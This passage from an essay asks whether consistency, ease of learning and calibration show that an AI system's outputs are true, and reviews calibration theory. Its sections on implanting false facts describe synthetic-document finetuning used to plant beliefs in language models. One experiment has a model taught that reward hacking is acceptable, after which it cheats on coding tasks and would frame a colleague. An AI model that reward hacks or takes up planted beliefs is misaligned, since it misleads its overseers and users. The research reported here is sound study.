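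ICM's labels are even less independent, since the model chooses each one after seeing the others. Their errors also seem to follow a pattern. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was just as accurate but had random errors, and models always did better with the ICM labels. They suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the wrong labels fit it too, and support each other for the same reason the right ones do.

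Qiu and colleagues repeatedly replaced a small model's answers to maths problems with new ones based on its other current answers. In early runs, the answers sometimes influenced each other too strongly and collapsed into a narrow range. The researchers suspect that these answers were highly coherent but less accurate. They reduced the problem by drawing half the new answers from the original prompt, without using the latest round.

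Using a different method on the same model doesn't guarantee independence either. If two methods are each right 80 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they should agree on 68 percent of yes-or-no questions. Farquhar and colleagues made this kind of comparison for CCS and PCA, which were both applied to the same activity. In every case, the two agreed more often than independent methods would.

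Agreement between different models is some evidence that an answer is true, but much less than the number of models suggests, because they learn from overlapping text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

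### Contradictions as evidence of error

Contradictions don't have this problem, because at least one of two contradictory answers is wrong however much the model's mistakes have in common.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and their negations, and it contradicts itself on 12 of the pairs. Each of those pairs contains exactly one wrong answer. In each of the other 88, the answers are either both right or both wrong. So the model has made between 12 and 188 mistakes in 200 answers. The test shows, without an answer key, that at least 6 percent of the answers are wrong, but it gives almost no information about how many are right.

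Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for contradictions in the outputs of systems whose decisions people can't judge directly. A chess engine may play far better than any human, but if it gives opposite evaluations to two equivalent positions, at least one of them must be wrong. They found such contradictions in a strong chess engine. They also found that GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible, and that an AI model deciding on bail would grant it to some defendants only after the researchers added a crime to their record.

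Paleka and colleagues later extended the approach to forecasts of world events, where the right answers may not be known for years. Models that violated more of the consistency conditions also tended to have worse Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency is therefore useful for comparing forecasters early.

Making forecasts consistent can improve them a little. The forecaster that gave 0.5 to Trump being elected and 0.7 to someone else could subtract 0.1 from each, giving 0.4 and 0.6. This would lower its average Brier score for the two forecasts from 0.37 to 0.36 if Trump wins, and from 0.17 to 0.16 if someone else does. The improvement is certain before the election, but it is much smaller than the 0.2 difference that the result makes.

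## Whether truth is easier to learn than error

A learning curve can reveal that the statements a system is learning follow a pattern, but false statements can follow patterns too, so fast learning does not show that the statements are true. If only true statements followed patterns, they would be easier to learn, and someone without an answer key could treat a rapid fall in error as a sign that the system was learning something true.

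### Learning curves as code lengths

If a model gives probability $p$ to an event that then happens, the most efficient code based on its predictions needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to record the event. The record takes 1 bit if the model gave the event a 50 percent chance, 0.01 bits for a 99 percent chance, and 6.6 bits for a 1 percent chance.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain how this works for a stream of data. Alice has a list of inputs with their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. They start with identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. For each input, Alice encodes the label using the model's current prediction, Bob decodes it using the same prediction, and both train their copies on it. By the end, Bob has all the labels and the trained model. The message takes

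$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

bits, where $p_{i-1}$ is the model's prediction after training on the first $i-1$ examples. This is log loss, added up instead of averaged and measured in bits. Each label counts before the model trains on it, so memorising a label saves nothing unless it helps to predict later ones.

Suppose Alice has 1,000 yes-or-no labels that came from fair coin tosses. Earlier tosses don't help predict later ones, so the best possible prediction is always 50 percent, and sending the labels takes 1,000 bits. Another 1,000 labels would take another 1,000 bits, however long the model had been learning.

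Now suppose that one of 1,024 possible rules produced the labels, and that the model starts by treating all the rules as equally likely. If half of the remaining rules predict "yes" for the next input, its label takes 1 bit to encode and rules out the half that predicted it wrongly. Ten such labels leave a single rule, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$. The other 990 labels take no bits, so the whole message takes 10 bits.

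Real data usually mix pattern and noise. If random noise flips 10 percent of the rule's labels, encoding each label takes about 0.47 bits even with a model that has learned the rule, so the message takes about 480 bits. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) split such a total into two parts. The first is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final model, here about 470. The second is the area between the learning curve and its final level, here about 10 bits, which they interpret as the number of bits needed to describe the model itself. In this sense, a simple model is one that a system can learn quickly. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) treats a similar gap as a penalty for complexity.

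Donoway and colleagues calculate the gap using the final model's loss on new data. The gap is close to zero for random labels, because there was nothing to learn, and also for a model that could already apply the rule before training. Both learning curves are flat, but the loss stays at 1 bit per label in the first case and 0 in the second, so distinguishing them requires the curve's height as well as its slope. The gap can even be negative if training makes a model worse at predicting new data.

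Robotics researchers have used falling error as a signal for curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that a learning system should get a reward when its predictions improve, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later built robots that chose activities this way. Such a robot moves on from anything it already predicts perfectly, and also from television static, which it can never predict. If it were rewarded for large errors instead, it could get stuck in front of the static.

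Neural networks can also memorise labels that have no pattern. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks could fit completely random labels, although this took longer than fitting the real ones. That year, Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise. So although memorisation can reduce training loss to zero, the loss falls more slowly when the labels are random.

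All of this applies equally to true and false rules. In the example with 1,024 rules, the message takes 10 bits whichever rule produced the labels, so a teacher who marks every answer with the same wrong rule produces the same kind of learning curve as one who uses the right rule. A model that started out more confident in the right rule would learn it faster, but that confidence would have to come from something other than these labels.

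### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

Training data often contain both right and wrong answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) investigated which a model comes to favour. The main experiments trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random, such as simplifying $6x+15-4x$ to $2x+11$. In another, they followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as $a(b+c)=ab+c$. Krestnikov expected models to favour whichever answers were easier to compress. A model has to memorise random errors one by one, while a false rule can be as short as a true one.

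Checking whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one is a biased test of whether training favors truth. Suppose half the solutions in the training data are correct and the other half contain random errors, split evenly among 16 forms. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives 50 percent to the correct solution and about 3 percent to each error. Each error is therefore harder to predict (5 bits, compared with 1 bit for the correct solution), even though the model gives the errors as a group the same probability as the correct solution.

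Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with all the possible errors together. If the model gives the correct solution probability $c$ and the $k$ possible errors probabilities $e_1,\dots,e_k$, then

$$\text{share}=\frac{c}{c+e_1+e_2+\dots+e_k} .$$

A model that only matches frequencies has a share of exactly 50 percent, however many forms the errors can take.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pairs in which the correct solution beats a random error | Share, consistent false rule (equal-length solutions) |
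|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the model favoured correct solutions over random errors, though much less than the comparison of pairs suggests. A second set of problems gave almost the same share, 59.4 percent. The smaller models' low shares don't show that they preferred errors, because small models spread probability over strings that never appeared in their data. On a related set of arithmetic problems, the smallest model gave correct solutions a share of only 64 percent even when its training data contained no false rule.

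When the false rules were consistent, models of every size showed no preference for the truth and followed the majority instead. When 60 percent of the solutions used the false rule, the smallest models favoured the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and when 80 percent did, they favoured it in 90 percent. Random errors had less influence. With four of them for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one a 20 percent share, but the largest of these models gave it 36 percent.

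The result for consistent errors also held for ordinary text. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs favoured the original in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs.

A further experiment varied how predictable the errors were. Each wrong solution added one of ten fixed amounts to the correct product of two numbers. In one condition, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the amount, so a model could learn to predict the error. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 43.4 percent in this condition, compared with 54.9 percent when the errors were random. When the amount depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49 percent. The difference between random and predictable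 errors persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

A share of 43.4 percent doesn't show that the model believed the false rule. Roughly 24 percent of the probability went to the wrong answer that the rule selected, and the rest was spread over other errors, so the correct answer was still much more probable than the rule's answer. The model may just have become less sure of the arithmetic. The conditions also used different problems, which makes them harder to compare.

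One consistent false rule did lose to the truth. It added the same constant to the first multiplication in every solution and left the remaining steps correct. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 55.6 percent. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but the false step may have conflicted with correct arithmetic elsewhere in the same solutions. Another experiment gives this idea some support. When Krestnikov built checks from other kinds of problem into the tasks with consistent errors, the smallest models favoured the correct solution in 71 percent of pairs, up from 47 percent. But that experiment didn't measure shares.

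Krestnikov has withdrawn several claims from the paper's first version. One was that models resist a false system more strongly the longer its description is. The first version reported that correct solutions won 47 percent of pairs against one false rule and 79 percent when there were two, but their share was actually 48 percent in both cases. A later test with false rules that stored between 1 and 64 constants didn't show the share rising with the number of constants either. Krestnikov also no longer claims that the preference for truth appears at every model size, or that consistent errors beat the truth because they are simpler. Consistent errors had seemed to win only because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability.

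These experiments measured how much probability the models ended up giving each answer, not how quickly they learned it, and Krestnikov treats compression as an interpretation, not an established mechanism. The results are still evidence against the hope that training favours truth as such. The correct solutions had an advantage because the errors were unpredictable.

A model can also learn to distinguish true statements from false ones without favouring either. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements appeared with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model learned to separate the two groups because a text that has been wrong so far is likely to contain more errors, and predicting this lowered its loss. This rewards the model for identifying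 which group it is dealing with, but not for treating one group as correct.

### Implanting false facts

Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, so a false rule had little to conflict with. A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal, which might make some falsehoods harder to teach it.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Their most successful method was synthetic document finetuning. They described a world in which the false fact was true and had another language model write 40,000 documents fitting that description, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained the Llama model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

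Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would believe the fact or merely repeat it, so they measured three aspects of what they call belief depth:

- **Generality.** A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery's kitchen and estimate its maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and debate the fact with another model over four turns.
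- **Internal representation.** They used probes to check whether the model's internal activity for the false fact resembled its activity for true statements. A stricter set of probes searched for any general difference between implanted falsehoods and truths.

The results depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Took hold, and the stricter probes could not detect any of them |
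| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Took hold, and the stricter probes missed three out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenges, but the stricter probes detected it |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and the stricter probes detected it |

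A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with a model designed to reason at length, longer reasoning did little to weaken the implanted beliefs.

Obvious errors were also slower to learn. The model began to learn most facts after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but more documents kept helping with the obviously false ones. The documents also had to be varied. In one case, training for the same number of steps on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 reduced the model's agreement with the false fact from 80 to 50 percent. On most of the tests, the probability that the original model gave to a false fact explained about 60 percent of the variation in how well the fact was learned.

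So truth can have an advantage once a system has learned enough for falsehoods to conflict with what it has learned. But the model favors whatever it already finds likely, and that isn't always true. For events after the training data ended, Slocum and colleagues chose surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The original model found the false versions, in which these events had not happened, more plausible than the true ones.

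The implanted falsehoods took hold better when the documents agreed with the imagined world and stated its facts directly. It made little difference whether the documents looked realistic or cited credible people and institutions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of coherence with false versions of 12 recent news events. They produced one set of training data by telling a model to assert the false outcome, and another by describing a world in which it had happened. Models trained on either set stated the falsehood. Those trained on the second, coherent set usually also represented the false outcome internally as more true than the real one, while those trained on the first tended to keep representing the real outcome as true.

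### What a model states and what it uses

A model may have a low loss on a false statement because it has learned to produce the statement, even if it doesn't represent it as true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The models gave similarly wrong answers to new questions, but in multiple-choice tests they still gave the correct options higher probabilities.

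Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether implanted facts affect decisions. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false fact. When completing a sentence about a country's capital, the models gave the false city a higher probability than the true one 96 to 100 percent of the time. Each model then played a guessing game in which it answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose among eight cities. The rule picked the false capital in only 3 to 21 percent of games, compared with 0.3 to 7 percent for models trained on true statements.

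The game somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the rule can correct one wrong answer in seven. But the gap also appeared in single answers. On questions that distinguished the true capital from the false one, the smallest model gave answers that fit the false capital 42 percent of the time, although it always favoured that capital when asked directly.

A fact could pass a direct test and still be affected by the false training. When Tian and Rizoiu halved the number of false statements, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still favoured the true capital in nearly half the cases. But those cases accounted for 12 of the 18 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital.

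Slocum and colleagues' documents influenced related tasks more than these repeated sentences did, probably because the documents were more varied. When they trained models on paraphrases of a single description instead, the models did about as well on direct questions but applied the fact less often elsewhere. Even with varied documents, the effect on related beliefs can be inconsistent. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports a small follow-up with three of the obviously false facts and Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Belief in the target fact, as measured by a probe, rose every time. Related beliefs rose in all three experiments with the smaller model, but clearly in only one of the three with the larger.

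The follow-up also found that the probabilities of related statements moved more when they started near 0 or 1, indicating strong belief, than when they started near 0.5. Training on false facts also narrowed the gap between the scores of other true and false statements. In the larger model, the average gap fell from 0.88 to 0.73. But it fell almost as far, to 0.75, after training on mathematics, so the falsehoods may not have been the only cause.

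A belief can even pass most tests of depth without guiding what a model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach the same Llama model that "reward hacking", or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, was an acceptable way to help developers find those flaws. The model endorsed this view on tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including when challenged. Jose and Stastny then trained it on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. If it really saw cheating as acceptable, learning to cheat should not have made it behave badly in other ways. Instead, it behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one where it could frame a colleague for misconduct. It also behaved worse than models that had learned to cheat without the documents.

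Jose and Stastny had more success when the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a connection the model had not already learned. Models trained on those documents adopted the views when they learned to cheat. The researchers conclude that synthetic documents can add new associations more reliably than override old ones. Their main experiment concerned a value judgement rather than a plain fact, but the result fits the law of gravity case, where the old belief also survived beneath the new one.

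Learning speed can therefore separate pattern from noise, but it separates truth from falsehood only when the falsehoods lack a pattern or conflict with much of what the system has already learned. Accurate data can also conflict with what the system has learned. A weather model trained on ERA5 has learned to expect too much drizzle, so accurate measurements of light rain would at first give it a higher loss than more data with ERA5's errors.

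## Whether calibration shows contact with the world

Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. One forecaster gives a 30 percent chance every day. Another gives 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, and it rains as often as those forecasts imply. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09. The first forecaster only needs to know how often it rains, while the second needs some way of telling wet days from dry ones in advance.

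### Calibration and resolution

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score separates the two abilities. If a forecaster gives the probability $p_b$ on a share $w_b$ of days, it rains on a fraction $\bar y_b$ of those days, and it rains on a fraction $\bar y$ of all days, then

$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\sum_b w_b(p_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_b w_b(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

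The table adds a forecaster who says 10 percent whenever the second forecaster says 90, and 90 whenever the second says 10.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 90% and 10% swapped | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The swapped forecasts are badly calibrated, but they contain as much information about the weather as the good ones. Anyone who noticed the mistake could swap them back and bring the score down to 0.09. Relabelling can't help the forecaster who always says 30 percent.

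Resolution is therefore much better evidence of a link to the weather. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days, and at least 22 of the 25 days a forecaster picks turn out wet. Someone choosing 25 days at random would do that well less than once in 700 billion attempts. The forecasts are almost certainly linked to the weather somehow, though the link might run through a faulty record.

People who use forecasts have other reasons to care about calibration. Foster and Hart (2022) explain in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that a traveller in an unfamiliar city can decide to carry an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70 percent, provided the local forecasts are calibrated. Otherwise the traveller would first have to learn what a local "70 percent" means. They also describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were badly calibrated, so its purchasing team had learned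 to buy more than was forecast. When the company switched to a more accurate and better-calibrated model, it lost money until the team dropped the habit.

### Certain of being calibrated

Forecasters can't establish their own calibration by reasoning alone. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that any probabilistically coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast is already certain of being well calibrated, whether or not they turn out to be.

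Dawid's forecaster starts with a probability distribution over everything they might observe. Each day's forecast is the probability of rain given all they have learned so far. Someone then picks a set of test days, such as all days with a forecast near 30 percent. The choice can depend on anything known the day before, but not on whether it rains. Let $y_n$ be 1 if it rains on the $n$th test day and 0 if not, let $p_n$ be the forecast, and let $e_n=y_n-p_n$ be the error. In outline, the proof is:

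1. Given what the forecaster knows the day before, they expect $e_n$ to be zero on average, because $p_n$ is their own probability of rain.
2. The variance of each error is at most $\tfrac14$, and the forecaster expects no correlation between errors on different days.
3. Consider the running total $e_1+e_2/2+e_3/3+\dots$ Its variance can never exceed $\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac1{2^2}+\tfrac1{3^2}+\dots\right)=\pi^2/24$, which is about 0.41.
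4. A running total whose steps average zero and whose variance stays bounded must settle down to some finite value, with probability one.
5. Whenever that total settles down, the plain average $(e_1+\dots+e_n)/n$ shrinks to zero. This average is the frequency of rain on the test days minus the average forecast.

If there are infinitely many test days, the frequency of rain will match the forecasts with probability one. But every probability in the proof is the forecaster's own. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid (2004) later wrote of a similar theorem that "probability 1" describes a state of belief that "could be quite out of touch with reality".

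Under the theorem, a forecaster with a bad record is as certain as ever of being calibrated in the long run. Suppose that each day a forecaster states a temperature that they think the real one is equally likely to be above or below, and over 100 days the real temperature is higher 80 times or more. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of this was less than one in a billion. But the forecaster takes the record into account when making the next forecast, and the theorem applies again from that day on.

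This certainty of being calibrated doesn't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, because every coherent forecaster must have it. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and therefore certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within the week. Roxanne's perfect record with her fuel gauge had the same defect.

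No choice of initial probabilities would make the certainty justified in every case, either. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, imagines weather that responds to the forecast. When the forecaster gives a chance $x$ of up to 50 percent, the real chance of rain is $x$ plus 50 percent. For higher forecasts, it is 100 percent minus $x$. It therefore rains on 80 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent, and on 30 percent of the days with a forecast of 70 percent. No forecast matches the frequency that follows it, yet a coherent forecaster would remain certain that the frequencies would soon match the forecasts.

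### Can a forecaster correct itself?

The natural response to a bad record is to recalibrate. If it has rained on only 20 percent of the days when a forecaster said 30 percent, they could say 20 percent the next time they would otherwise say 30. Dawid thought this sensible but incoherent, because the forecaster's 30 percent was already their probability given everything they knew, including the record. Using the same record again to reach 20 percent would give one event two probabilities.

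This troubled Dawid because he accepted a version of what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving zero probability to anything that might really happen. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, but coherence requires them to give zero probability to being miscalibrated. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it seems to work and adjust or discard when it doesn't. He acknowledged that this is incoherent and doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

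Kadane was less troubled. To have the initial probabilities that Dawid's theorem assumes, a forecaster would need to anticipate every future observation and scientific discovery and decide in advance how to respond to each. Someone who had done that would already have decided how to respond to a bad record, so it is unclear why getting one should change their mind. But nobody can do that, and a person who recalibrates may just be admitting that their initial probabilities left something out.

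The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush argues that recalibration can be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains that her approach avoids Dawid's result by using a separate probability function for the forecaster's reliability. In Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, $P$ stands for the person's degrees of belief and $PR$ for objective probability. Her rule is

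$$P\big(q\mid P(q)=x\ \text{ and }\ PR(q\mid P(q)=x)=y\big)=y .$$

If you believe $q$ to degree $x$, and things you believe to that degree have an objective probability of $y$, then you should believe $q$ to degree $y$. A forecaster who says 30 percent, but learns that events she gives 30 percent have a real chance of 20 percent, should move to 20. Roush derives this rule from the Principal Principle, which holds that people's degrees of belief should match what they take the objective probabilities to be. Believing that the two differ violates that principle but not the probability axioms, which don't constrain how two different functions are related.

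The rule also covers uncertain evidence. Roush describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel and then notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where thin air can impair people's thinking without their realising it. Suppose she was 90 percent sure of her answer, thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is impaired, and would give the answer only a 50 percent chance of being right if she were. She should then be 70 percent sure, because $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.7$.

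The pilot could ask how reliable her new figure is, and then how reliable the next one is. Roush argues in *Second Guessing* (2009) that this does not require endless doubt, because each new correction needs new evidence. After moving from 30 to 20 percent, a forecaster would have to look at past cases in which they had made exactly that correction. There are fewer such cases at every stage, so the evidence soon runs out.

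Roush rejects one of the usual idealisations, that a rational person knows their own degrees of belief perfectly, and says that her rule appears to be coherent only without it. She hasn't found a mistake in Dawid's proof. For a learning system, Dawid's practical advice may be enough. Engineers can treat a network's output as a reading from an instrument and use a second program to correct it, whether or not the two together form one coherent believer. On either approach, the correction can only be as good as the evidence about reliability, which has to come from outcomes.

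### Calibration without knowledge

A good calibration score doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about what produces the outcomes, even though the outcomes come from outside the forecaster. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), which treats forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent that picks the weather to make the forecaster look bad.

An adversary who controls the weather can prevent a forecaster who doesn't randomise from being calibrated. The adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keeps it dry otherwise, so the calibration error is at least 0.5. But if the forecaster picks each forecast partly at random, and the adversary must set the weather before seeing it, the forecaster can become calibrated whatever the adversary does.

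Foster and Hart give a simple method. The forecaster uses only a fixed list of forecasts, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent. For each forecast $x$, they keep track of the gap

$$G(x)=\text{rainy days after forecast }x\;-\;x\times\text{all days with forecast }x ,$$

which is positive if it has rained more often than the forecast implied. Each day, the forecaster does the following:

1. If some forecast on the list has a gap of zero, use it.
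2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has a positive gap and the higher one a negative gap. There must be such a pair, because the gap for 0 percent can't be negative and the gap for 100 percent can't be positive.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

Suppose the forecaster has said 40 percent on 50 days, 23 of them rainy, and 50 percent on 40 days, 14 of them rainy. The gaps are $23-20=3$ and $14-20=-6$. The forecaster should therefore say 40 percent with probability ⅔ and 50 percent with probability ⅓. To see why this works, add up the squares of all the gaps and ask how the total will change. If the forecast is $c$, and $a$ is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, the main part of the change is $2G(c)(a-c)$. On average this comes to

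$$\text{rain: } 2\left[\tfrac23(3)(0.6)+\tfrac13(-6)(0.5)\right]=0.4,$$

$$\text{dry: } 2\left[\tfrac23(3)(-0.4)+\tfrac13(-6)(-0.5)\right]=0.4 .$$

The result is the same whether or not it rains. If the forecaster simply said 50 percent, a dry day would add 6 to the total, and an adversary choosing the weather could make the day dry. The remaining 0.4 comes from the gap between 40 and 50 percent, so a list with smaller steps reduces it. A slightly refined version of the method guarantees a long-run calibration error of no more than half the spacing, which is 5 percentage points for steps of ten and half a point for steps of one.

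This method doesn't use air pressure, clouds or even the order of wet and dry days. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it repairs the past record instead of predicting the next day. It would work equally well if the "days" were a mixture of elections, football matches and coin tosses. The person in Searle's weather room could use it with a pencil and some dice to become calibrated about slips of paper without knowing that they were about rain.

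Foster and Hart suggest that this may partly explain well-known forecasting records. The website FiveThirtyEight, for instance, gave a 10 percent chance to 107,962 outcomes, and 9 percent of them happened. Foster and Hart argue that calibration on yes-or-no events is so easy to achieve that we shouldn't be surprised to find it. They don't claim that such forecasters deliberately balance their errors, and they point out that people also judge forecasters by accuracy.

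### Testing calibration on chosen days

Checking calibration separately on many sets of days is a much harder test. Dawid's theorem allows this, since it covers any test set that someone can choose in advance.

Dawid's example is a forecaster who assumes that each day's rain is independent of the last. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, this forecaster gives a chance of $(r+1)/(n+2)$, which soon settles near the overall frequency. Suppose the weather is really a Markov chain, in which the chance of rain depends on the day before. It rains on 65 percent of days after a wet day and 15 percent of days after a dry one, or 30 percent of days overall. The forecaster ends up saying about 30 percent every day and is well calibrated, but still says about 30 percent on days after rain, when the actual chance is 65 percent.

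To pass both this test and the overall one, a forecaster has to say about 65 percent after wet days and 15 percent after dry ones. That improves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.16. A forecaster therefore needs resolution to be calibrated on the right sets of days.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes Dawid's criterion of "computable calibration", which requires forecasts to be calibrated on every set of days that a computer program could pick out. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet this criterion for the same outcomes must eventually agree.

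If two forecasters both pass every test, their forecasts must converge. Suppose instead that the first kept giving chances of rain at least 10 points higher than the second. A program could pick out exactly those days, and on them the first forecaster's average would be at least 10 points above the second's. Both averages could not match the same frequency of rain, so at least one forecaster would fail a test. Dawid proposed treating the agreed values as the objectively correct forecasts for those outcomes.

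This is the strongest argument for taking calibration as a sign of contact with the world, because only one set of long-run forecasts can pass the tests, given the outcomes. But the correct forecasts depend on what information the forecasters use. Someone with satellite images and someone who knows only yesterday's weather can each pass all the tests their information allows and still disagree. Even forecasters with the same information are only guaranteed to agree eventually. As *On Individual Risk* (2014) points out, one could change the forecasts for any finite number of people or days without failing a test, so no single case gets a definite correct value.

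A computer program that forecasts without randomising also can't be sure of passing, because another program can work out the weather that always contradicts its forecasts. *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* constructs a randomised forecasting scheme that passes whatever the outcomes are, for any countable collection of test sets, meaning any collection that could be written as a numbered list.

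A forecaster who starts out ignorant can pass the harder tests too, but only by learning from the outcomes. If the list includes "days after rain" and the weather is the Markov chain, a forecaster who passes must end up giving 65 and 15 percent. With only the overall test, they could pass for ever without learning the pattern.

The amount of data is a more practical limit. Estimating a frequency near 30 percent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 320 days. Ten years of daily forecasts would be enough to check about 11 non-overlapping groups of days, but twenty yes-or-no facts about each day define more than a million possible groups.

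### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Computer scientists have developed versions of this idea for limited data. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups, which can overlap. For example, a hospital might require its risk scores to be calibrated for women, for people over 70, for diabetics, and for every combination of these that contains enough patients.

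The basic method searches for a group of patients, and a range of scores within it, where the average score differs from the frequency of the outcome. It shifts those scores by the difference and searches again until it finds no such gap. The search must end, because shifting the scores of a fraction $w$ of patients by a gap $g$ lowers the Brier score by $wg^2$, and the Brier score cannot fall below zero. If every patient starts with a score of 50 percent, the Brier score starts at 0.25. If the method corrects only gaps of at least 0.1 that affect at least 1 percent of patients, each correction lowers the Brier score by at least 0.0001, so there can be at most 2,500 corrections.

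In 2021, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related standard called outcome indistinguishability. For a set of patients, for example, it compares their real outcomes with made-up ones drawn at random according to the forecasts. A patient with a forecast 20 percent chance of a heart attack has a 20 percent chance of having one in the made-up data. The forecasts meet the standard if no test in a chosen collection can distinguish the made-up data from the real data.

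The standard gets stricter as the tests get more information. When the tests can use a patient's characteristics, outcome and forecast, the standard amounts to multicalibration. In stricter versions, the tests can also look up other patients' forecasts or read the forecasting program's code. In every version, the forecasts only have to pass the chosen tests. If none of the tests uses patients' diets, for example, the forecasts could be badly wrong for vegetarians.

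Passing every possible test would show only that a forecaster's forecasts were right. The two models that differ on whether rain causes a high gauge reading or the reverse would pass or fail together, as would forecasters whose sentence "$a$ is $W$" is about different cities. A weather model that passed every test against ERA5 would also have matched ERA5's excess drizzle.

Passing so many tests would still make some explanations of the forecasts much less likely. A forecaster could no longer pass just by balancing its past errors across the overall record. To pass on every kind of day, it would have to respond to whatever distinguishes one kind from another. Richens and colleagues proved something similar about agents that succeed at many different goals.

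### Certain of reaching the truth

Coherent forecasters are certain that they will be calibrated, meaning that their probabilities will match observed frequencies. They are also certain of the stronger claim that, as they collect more data, they will become sure of whichever hypotheses are true.

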